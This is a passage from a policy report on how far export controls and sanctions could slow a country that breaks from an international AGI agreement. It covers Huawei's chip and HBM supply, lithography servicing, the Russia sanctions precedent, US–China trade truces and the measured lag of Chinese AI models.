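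A country that has relied on foreign factories cannot quickly switch to its own. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Huawei needed at least two years to redesign its Ascend 910 chip and have it made in China, and the Chinese version had fewer working cores. China has already gone through that delay, but another defector would still face it.

### The memory

CXMT makes most of China's HBM, by stacking memory dies and wiring them together, but it still sells almost nothing except standard memory for computers and phones. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect its HBM production to grow quickly from almost nothing:

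| End of year | CXMT's total capacity (wafers a month) | Capacity used for HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

Most of those wafers will go to waste for now. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of the dies for CXMT's HBM3 work and that 70% of the output survives stacking, which leaves about 25%. Stacked dies can crack, warp or overheat, and losses grow with stack height. CXMT still struggles to supply eight-die stacks reliably, while Nvidia's suppliers are working through similar trouble with newer-generation twelve-die stacks.

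CXMT also has little commercial reason to increase HBM output quickly. Standard memory earns higher margins than HBM during the present shortage, and a wafer of it holds more than three times as many bits. CXMT's share prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect its HBM output to grow because they assume the government will press the company to make more. A government racing to build AGI would presumably press much harder.

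Until then, Huawei has two ways around the shortage. It can smuggle foreign HBM, as some Chinese companies do by importing partly assembled modules and removing the memory for use in their own chips. It can also do without HBM. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR, a version of the 950, uses a slower kind of memory found in phones. The chip has only half the bandwidth of the 910C, so it is much better suited to reading a prompt, when it does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches, than to writing the answer.

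Huawei is also designing its own HBM and will present a paper on it in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A better design could make each stack faster, but CXMT would still need enough wafers and would still have to stack the dies. The shortage looks likely to last through 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

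### Packaging and software

Packaging is the smallest of Huawei's problems in making chips. Chinese firms have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond one die to another. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter.

Huawei will depend on this strength more each year. It plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations, so that the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, has four times the performance of the 950. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies vertically, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia's chips should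 have vertically stacked processor dies in 2028.

Even if Huawei keeps to this schedule, Epoch AI expects its chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Huawei has already moved some dates forward. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of the next chip, the Ascend 960, will arrive three quarters early, though Huawei admits that it cannot meet demand. *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (ServerNews, 2026) gives that chip's memory as 288 gigabytes. The smaller of the two 950 versions with HBM has 96 gigabytes, so the same supply of memory will be enough for only a third as many of the new chips.

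Software determines how much of a chip's speed its owner can use. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much text per chip with one software package as with another. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's, which is one reason H100e values overstate what Huawei's chips can do. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together, up to 8,192 in the system due at the end of 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. However, chips at opposite ends of Huawei's system communicate over shared links that can become congested, so programmers have to keep related work on nearby chips.

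A cutoff might help Huawei improve its software. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. If they had nothing else to buy, Huawei would get many more demanding users, who help improve software by finding its faults. Huawei would still need years to catch up, but software is the one stage where no foreign government can withhold what the company lacks.

### How much compute the factories produce

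Epoch AI built its estimate for 2026 by asking how many Ascends each source of memory could support. The last column multiplies its figures by each chip's approximate value in H100e:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
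| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100 equivalents. It expects Nvidia to produce 23 million in the same year from 5.9 million chips, so Huawei would make a quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much compute. At the favourable end of Epoch AI's range, the figure is 6%. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of this estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls the result speculative.

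Only part of this production would survive an embargo. The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out this year, and smuggling may stop. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 120,000 H100e in 2026, or half a percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects that figure to reach just under a million in 2028, still only about 1% of the nearly hundred million Nvidia would be making. Including the 950PR, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100e in 2026 with Chinese memory of any kind. An embargo on memory could not prevent Huawei from making these chips, though they are poor for many tasks.

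A forecast from September 2025 gives some idea of how far such estimates can miss. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and estimated that CXMT's memory would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000. The CXMT estimate was close to Epoch AI's current figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. But they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and half of Huawei's chips this year use it. Partners planning a cutoff should probably expect the target to find substitutes that are worse than the missing part but good enough to keep its factories running.

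Patel and colleagues also estimated that, with HBM for every die, Huawei could have produced more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's low count of chips is consistent with SemiAnalysis's high count of dies, because SMIC may be able to make millions of dies and still supply few finished chips. An embargo that let HBM through would therefore fail quickly, because the dies could already have been made.

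### Why controls on chipmaking machines act so slowly

The 2019 ban on selling EUV machines to China still limits what SMIC can print. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) notes that the machine would not be commercially viable before 2030, and that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before. By July 2026 the prototype had not made any chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

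Unlike the EUV ban, the bans on DUV machines came after China had bought many of them, and those machines still work. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML DUV machines that China stockpiled before the restrictions took effect. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) counts 343 DUV machines in use for advanced chipmaking.

The later bans are also incomplete. Only the most advanced DUV machines are off limits to the whole country, according to TrendForce. Chinese companies can still buy the less advanced ones unless the rules bar them by name. Patel and colleagues say that one of those models, ASML's NXT:1980, can make 7 nm-class chips and that ASML may even sell it to some of SMIC's factories. China imported $30.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, two thirds of it from Japan and the Netherlands, according to Gradient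 Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages*.

If the partners stopped all these sales tomorrow, SMIC's production would keep rising while the company installed machines it had already received, and then level off.

China also makes its own DUV machines, but very few. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Its article *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* lists the planned recipients of the first machines as SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. In October, Chiu judged that these machines were not yet ready for production. At 20 a year, the company would need 17 years to replace the 343 machines that China now relies on. Chinese toolmakers supply about 20% of all the chipmaking tools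 that China uses but only 1% of the lithography machines, according to Nikkei figures in Tom's Hardware's *China only produces 1% of critical litho chipmaking tools*.

### Withdrawing service from installed machines

The partners could restrict China's use of the machines it already has by refusing to maintain them. ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories full time to calibrate machines and replace parts. In ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, some experts suggest that without this help every such machine would stop working within a year. If so, withdrawing service would take effect several times faster than withholding new machines, which Grunewald expected to take about five years to affect AI models.

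There are good reasons to doubt that estimate. Most of the engineers are Chinese, and ChinaTalk expects them to stay and fix the same machines for a higher salary. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are no longer allowed to service machines in China's advanced factories, but SMIC's capacity has kept growing. That is fairly strong evidence that Chinese factories can keep etching and deposition machines running without their makers, or replace them.

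Nobody has tried the same with lithography, where China has much less to fall back on. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and an engineer has to replace it. The main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to take over, but ChinaTalk concludes that nobody knows what would happen. If the machines stopped, it says, the result could be a "death knell" for China's advanced chipmaking for some years.

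Even then, Huawei would keep getting chips for a while. If every lithography machine failed on the same day, Huawei could still finish the dies that had already reached packaging, which takes about two months. If the machines instead wore out over a year, it would keep getting finished chips, in declining numbers, for about 14 months. The factories might extend this by using parts from some machines to repair others. The partners would also need to cover memory factories, since CXMT uses DUV machines too.

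The main obstacle so far is agreement among allies. The MATCH Act, the American bill that the Dutch government rejected in November, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American rules before Washington imposed its own, according to The Next Web. It would ban the sale and servicing of the most essential tools throughout China, except in factories that American or allied companies control, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor. In early December it had not become law. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet that opposes the bill.

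An AGI agreement could include a promise to withdraw service from any defector, which would avoid the 150-day delay and much of the quarrel. But the threat loses force with time, since partners will have less service to withdraw if China's own lasers and lithography machines improve. Chiu argues that foreign servicing is speeding up that work, so if partners save the measure for an emergency, it may no longer have much effect.

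### Do controls hasten self-sufficiency?

A common objection to export controls is that they push China to build a chip industry it would not otherwise have built. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, argues that China is building the industrial base to get around the controls entirely within five years.

Chinese production has grown. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Cambricon, a smaller designer, aimed to deliver 500,000 chips, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest customer. Patel and colleagues cite reports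 that factories built for Huawei could produce more than SMIC by 2026, though 3DTested doubts that these factories can make data-centre chips yet. Hua Hong has also joined the effort, as part of a plan to increase advanced chip output fivefold, described in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

The effect of the controls on Chinese production depends on what they restrict. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, so it probably speeds up production. Beijing has had the same effect since 2025 by discouraging purchases from Nvidia, and might have done so without the ban. Bans on memory, machines and foreign manufacturing slow production because they limit what Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 5 million 910Cs with enough HBM, but 300,000 without it, which suggests that the restrictions on parts have reduced Huawei's output far more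 than extra demand has increased it.

The production figures do not suggest that China will become self-sufficient within five years. Huawei's chip output nearly doubled in 2026, but worldwide compute sales have been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Production of chips with Chinese HBM is growing faster, though from a tiny base, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over them to shrink from nearly 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. In a very optimistic case for 2030, with Chinese memory makers devoting 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents. That is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

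But a defector doesn't need to match Nvidia. Twelve million H100e a year would be several times China's stock today, and quite possibly enough for an AGI project. The objection is therefore stronger for a cutoff in the 2030s than for one now. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) similarly argues that the controls so far have slowed China, while older machines have let it narrow the gap.

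### How long home production would take to double China's stock

Suppose a complete cutoff began at the start of 2027, when China had about 3 million H100e, and no more foreign chips or memory got in. The table shows how long Chinese factories would take to add another 3 million, ignoring chips that wear out:

| Chips counted | H100e made in 2026 | Years to double the stock at the 2026 rate | Years if production grows as expected |
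|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's, with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 25 | 2.7 |
| Huawei's, with any Chinese memory | 500,000 | 6 | 2.4 |
| All Chinese designers', with any Chinese memory | 550,000 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The last column assumes that production with Chinese HBM grows steadily from 120,000 H100e in 2026 to Epoch AI's figure of one million in 2028, then continues at the same rate. It also assumes that production with slower memory stays constant. The bottom row assumes that other Chinese designers get about 30% of the country's HBM and use it equally well.

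Without a cutoff, a stock growing 2.5-fold a year would double in nine months. After a cutoff, China would need a little over two years to double its stock if its factories kept expanding as planned, and five to six years if they never expanded. The actual time would probably fall between these estimates, because CXMT's plans depend partly on foreign machines that an embargo would block.

In the first year, expected growth in China's own chip production would add nearly 900,000 H100e. That would replace about a fifth of the 4.5 million H100e China would have gained without the cutoff, leaving it with 52% of its expected compute instead of 40%.

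A determined government could exceed the table's figures by diverting memory capacity from other uses. Half of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2026 would be about 175,000 wafers a month, nearly six times what Wang and colleagues expect it to use for HBM. Phones and computers would become scarcer, but a state racing to build AGI might accept that. SMIC could probably supply the dies. In 2025, however, CXMT lacked the extra equipment needed to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, and Patel and colleagues thought well-targeted sanctions could slow the conversion "massively". If a cutoff has to work within two years, withholding the machines that drill and stack memory may matter more than withholding lithography machines, which get most of the attention.

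## Wider sanctions and the target's retaliation

Besides cutting off chips, partners trying to stop a breakaway AGI project could freeze the defector's foreign reserves, bar its banks from international payments and stop buying its exports. These measures can hurt an economy within days, while a chip embargo takes about three months to deprive the defector of even a fifth of its compute. But they mostly hurt people outside the project, so they stop it only if the government gives in.

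### How often sanctions work, and how long they take

The largest collection of cases, the Global Sanctions Database, covers 1,547 sanctions imposed between 1950 and 2023. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a research review that uses the database, concludes that sanctions often do large and lasting economic damage. However, studies of many cases found that sanctions changed the target's policy only about a quarter of the time.

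Thirty years ago, most political scientists thought sanctions almost never worked. They had mostly studied cases such as the American embargo on Cuba, which were famous because the target never gave in. The figure of a quarter is also biased downward, because a government that expects to give in under sanctions will often give in to the threat, so no sanction is imposed or counted. Another dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, includes threats, and targets changed their policies in over half of its cases. Even that dataset leaves out governments that drop a plan before anyone threatens them. The Global Sanctions Database may instead overstate success, because it relies on public statements by the governments that imposed the sanctions, and they have reason to call a failure a success.

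Threats work better when the demand is precise and the target expects high costs. An AGI agreement could meet both conditions by stating the penalty for leaving. But a state that has already expelled the inspectors knew the penalty and left anyway, so it would be harder to coerce. Felbermayr and colleagues stress that the costs must be weighed against what is at stake for the target. Sanctions over human rights succeed more often than those over territory or regime change, and they seldom make an authoritarian government halt a military operation already under way. A government that thinks AGI will decide its future would probably be about as stubborn.

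Sanctions imposed in the 2010s that have since ended lasted 2.7 years on average. The true average is longer because this figure excludes sanctions still in force. Many sanctions end quickly, but a few last for decades. Some ended because the governments imposing them gave up, which happens more often with trade sanctions and travel bans than with other kinds.

When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to argue that sanctions would force it out within a year. The United States and its allies went to war after about five months, before that prediction could be tested. Partners facing an AGI project that might finish in a year or two could also lose patience before sanctions had time to work.

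### Russia after February 2022

The financial measures against Russia took effect about as fast as sanctions can. Within days of the invasion on 24 February 2022, Western governments froze roughly half of the Russian central bank's reserves, about $300 billion. On 28 February the rouble fell by as much as 30%, and the central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20%. Russia also restricted the movement of money out of the country. About six weeks after the invasion, in early April, the rouble was back near its pre-war value. Russia was still fighting on 10 June, 15 weeks after the invasion, when the interest rate was back at 9.5%.

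A shock like that would hurt an AGI project less than it would hurt most of the economy, because the project already has its chips and can pay its engineers and electricity bills in local currency. It needs foreign money mainly to buy more chips, so financial sanctions would help most by making it harder to pay smugglers. Banks have reason to be careful, since the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in penalties for handling payments for countries under American sanctions.

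Sanctions also cut Russia's chip supply sharply at first. According to *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, Russia imported $80 million to $100 million of the main types of chips a month before 2022, and more than $160 million in December 2021, possibly to build a stockpile. After the invasion, imports fell steeply from every country except China. After a short adjustment, Russia began to get its chips through China, Hong Kong and other transit countries.

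That recovery took months. Russia imported $2.45 billion of microchips in the first nine months of 2022, up from $1.8 billion in the same months of 2021, according to Ukrinform's *Despite sanctions, Russia increases microchip imports in 2022*. These totals are too large to match the monthly figures, so they probably cover more kinds of chips. They also measure the value of the imports rather than the number of chips, and Russia may have been paying more for each chip.

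Russia certainly paid more later, though no more than a government racing for AGI could afford. The median price of the sanctioned goods that Russia bought from China rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, according to a Bank of Finland study reported by Fortune (2025). KSE (2026), the research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks a narrower list of goods that matter most for weapons. It relies largely on what Russia's trading partners report, because full Russian customs data end in 2023. KSE found that by 2025 Russia was paying China a premium of about 300% for these goods, or four times the usual price. Across all Russia's suppliers, the premium stayed below 50% for most of the war.

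The sanctions still reduced Russia's imports. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, used Russian customs data to study Western bans on goods that had made up 36% of the value of Russia's pre-war imports. They found that imports of these goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55%. That figure counts a German part replaced with a Chinese one as a loss, so what Russia could obtain probably fell by less.

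Some of the best-known routes around the sanctions carried little trade. Trade through Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan replaced only about 5% of the imports Russia lost, according to a European development bank estimate in The Bell's *Russia's big sanctions workaround*. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that most restricted technology reached Russia through larger trading countries, including China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

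### Why AI servers are harder to reroute

The chips in Russian missiles are mostly ordinary. Ukrainian investigators found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them of American origin. Companies sell nearly a trillion chips a year worldwide, and most are cheap parts that also go into cars, medical devices and household electronics (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). No supplier can track every shipment of these parts through every reseller.

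AI servers are few, large and expensive, and a serious project needs thousands of them. American prosecutors allege that three men tried in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million, using fake buyers in Thailand. That order was worth more than Russia's total imports of the main types of chips in a normal month before the war. One company's compliance checks stopped it, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. Nvidia also refuses to service diverted systems, whereas the microcontrollers in missiles don't need servicing.

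Russia had more trouble getting advanced processors than ordinary chips. A reseller in Dubai can supply standard chips, but a company needs a manufacturer such as TSMC to make its own designs. TSMC stopped supplying its Russian partners almost immediately after the invasion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). In June 2022 Taiwan banned exports to Russia of chips that ran faster than 25 megahertz, had more than 144 pins or handled 32 bits or more at a time. Those limits cover almost every modern processor, including those that the Russian firms MCST and Baikal Electronics had designed for TSMC to make.

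Russia kept importing standard processors for longer. Russian customs recorded imports of about 537,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2023 and only 37,000 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*. Russian companies dispute the fall, and the black market for American technology is well established.

Russia could also buy from China, a huge manufacturing economy outside the coalition. If China were the defector, it would have no comparable supplier. Even so, smuggled chips make up an estimated third of China's compute, which shows that AI servers can be rerouted when the profit is high enough.

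### Six weeks of design software

Russia could not hurt the West enough in the first year to make it lift its sanctions. China can retaliate much harder. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them.

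The two countries reached a truce in Geneva that May, but American officials came to think that China was violating the spirit of the truce by approving licences slowly. They responded by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). BIS sent letters to two of the three main suppliers, Cadence and Siemens, on 23 May. The third, Synopsys, received its letter on 29 May and that day suspended its financial guidance for the rest of the year (Synopsys, 2025).

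The restriction stayed in place after talks in London in June, until BIS withdrew it on 2 July. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that Cadence was then restoring its customers' access. Siemens had fully restored its customers' access by 3 July, according to Hemmelgarn (2025).

The restriction lasted less than six weeks. By Grunewald's estimates, it could not have slowed Chinese AI before 2027, at least a year and a half after the United States gave it up. It may still have been useful in bargaining over rare earths, which was its purpose.

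The same thing happened again that autumn. On 30 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own at least half of. In October China added five more rare earths to its controls, along with some battery materials and processing technology, and claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and in November both governments suspended their new rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 they extended the suspensions to 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

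| Measure | Imposed | Withdrawn or suspended | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on design software (Cadence and Siemens) | 23 May 2025 | 2 July 2025 | Under 6 weeks |
| US limits on design software (Synopsys) | 29 May 2025 | 2 July 2025 | Under 5 weeks |
| US Affiliates Rule | 30 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | Under 6 weeks |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | November 2025 | About a month |
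| China's licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | Still in force | 20 months |

China gave up less than the United States did. It never suspended the licences of April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a news blog post. Consistent with that, AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. In the same article, Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says China has learned to keep its promises "step by step". Holding back concessions leaves China something to bargain with if Washington hardens its position.

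The truce has not stopped every new control. The American rule of November 2026 on data centres serving Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The truce expires about five weeks before existing data centres need licences, so negotiators could trade the rule away before those data centres lose any Chinese customers.

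### The coalition pays first

A chip embargo on China would have the same problem on a larger scale. Chipmakers would lose sales on the first day, and carmakers and arms manufacturers could run short of magnets soon afterwards. The embargo would affect China's AI programme much later. At the recent rate of growth, a six-week embargo would leave the programme with about 10% less compute than expected, or no less if it still had a backlog of chips to install. If the embargo then ended, suppliers could ship some of the delayed orders.

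Felbermayr and colleagues report that the costs to countries imposing sanctions are usually small and short-lived. But those countries are usually much bigger than their targets, and they choose when to act and what to restrict. A coalition facing China would have less of both advantages, and the defector would choose the date. The finding would apply better to a small defector. If the defector were the United States, its partners would be sanctioning the country that imposes almost half of the world's sanctions in most years.

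A coalition also depends on its members' confidence in one another. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that Washington's frequent policy changes make it hard for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. A Dutch government that expects Washington to settle with the defector in six weeks has little reason to give up ASML's sales in the meantime.

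### Would partners hold out against a breakout?

None of these disputes was about AGI. The United States gave up its limits on design software in a dispute over tariffs and magnets. Governments that believed a rival was a year from a decisive and dangerous technology would probably accept far greater losses, as they do in wartime. The response to Russia offers some support for this. European countries had been the largest buyers of Russian oil, but by early 2023 they bought almost none, and the coalition's export controls were still in place in 2026.

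That reply is persuasive for an open breakout, where a government expels inspectors and announces its intentions, but weaker when the evidence is disputed. Partners would feel the shortage of magnets immediately, while their intelligence agencies might still be arguing over what a data centre was for. Some governments would also doubt that AGI was close, or that it would be decisive, and their doubts would grow with the cost of the embargo.

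Higher stakes strengthen the defector's resolve too. The defector only has to hold out until it finishes building AGI, and it can gain time by offering small concessions, such as readmitting a few inspectors or releasing some rare earths, in return for a pause in the embargo. If its partners accept a three-month pause, the defector gets three more months of deliveries, which they cannot take back.

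## From less compute to weaker models: what the controls did to Chinese AI

Even if its members keep it up, an embargo works only if it leaves the defector with weaker AI. The American chip controls have a mixed record on this. Since 2022 China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months.

### Measuring the gap

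The usual way to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones is to take a Chinese model's score on some set of tests, find the day an American model first scored as high, and count the time between. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since, so a figure taken on release day understates the usual lag.

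The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale. By that measure every leading model since 2023 has been American.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and assumes that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI (2026) used this method on V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about eight months behind in April 2026. The tests DeepSeek chose for its own report put the model two months behind. V4 Pro came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three sets of mathematics contest problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results.

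Public tests probably understate the gap because developers can tune their models to them and the questions can end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap about twice as large on private tests as on public ones.

Britain's AI Security Institute measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber ability specifically in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry does the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. The leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks on software by itself. Anthropic had announced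 the first model able to do this five months earlier.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model with public closed models, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, April 2026 | 8 |
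| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, private tests | 8–10 |
| UK AISI | Open with closed models on cyber, July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Barry | Open with closed models on cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 |

Estimates for a single model can fall almost anywhere in this range. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the newest American models in a test of building web pages and other interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing centres, found K3 "significantly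 below" the newest leading models at cyber tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

The gap seems to have narrowed. Stanford University's AI Index puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). UK AISI measured a gap in cyber capabilities of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap didn't narrow steadily, though. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb finds that it was widest, at nearly ten months, with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. The 17-benchmark analysis finds that it was narrowest one month later, with DeepSeek's R1.

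Most of these figures cover only publicly available models. American companies have stronger models that they have not released to the public. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The true gap is therefore larger than the published one. Chinese companies presumably hold models back for a while too, so the amount to add to the published gap is the difference between the American and Chinese delays, which nobody outside the companies knows.

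### How a sevenfold gap in chips shrinks to months

Having a seventh of the leader's compute sounds as if it should put a country many years behind. It would put it about one year behind, because the leader's own position improves roughly sevenfold in a year. Suppose the compute available for training grows by a factor G each year, and better algorithms make each chip go A times as far. If the leader has k times the follower's compute and both use the same algorithms, then

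lag in years = ln k / ln (G × A)

If G is 2.5, its recent value, and A is 3, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a sevenfold advantage amounts to a lag of just under twelve months.

Chinese developers have done better than that. By the same formula, a country with about a quarter of the leader's compute would lag by eight months, and one with 60% would lag by three months.

Chinese developers have come close to American models with much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 16 times as high, though it labels that figure speculative. GPT-5 scored 150 on the capabilities index and V3.2 scored 146. V3.2 also beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nine months older and had taken eight times as much compute. At Scher's rate, nine months of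 better algorithms would reduce the compute needed by a factor of a little over two. DeepSeek reduced it by a further factor of more than three.

Part of the explanation is that reproducing a known result takes less compute than reaching it first. OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-120b, came within about a point of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in August 2025 with roughly a seventh of the compute. Followers read published papers, see which approaches worked, and skip most of the experiments that failed.

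Chinese developers also had far more good chips than the rules were meant to allow, because they could buy H800s and H20s legally, smuggle in other chips and rent more abroad. Shortages take time to affect models. If Grunewald is right that the delay is one to two years, the Chinese models of 2026 mostly reflect the chips developers could get in 2024 and 2025.

The same formula can be used to estimate roughly what a complete cutoff would do. Without new chips, the follower would improve threefold a year through algorithms alone, while the leader improved 7.5-fold. The follower would fall about five and a half months further behind for each year of the cutoff. A country that started four months behind would be nine and a half months behind after one year and fifteen after two. This assumes that the follower still learns new algorithms as fast as the leader does, which isolation might prevent.

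### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without ever seeing the leader's weights. This mostly saves the compute needed to find good answers. To teach a model to solve hard problems, the leader may have it attempt each one many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed, which uses a lot of compute. The follower can get a successful attempt by paying for a single query.

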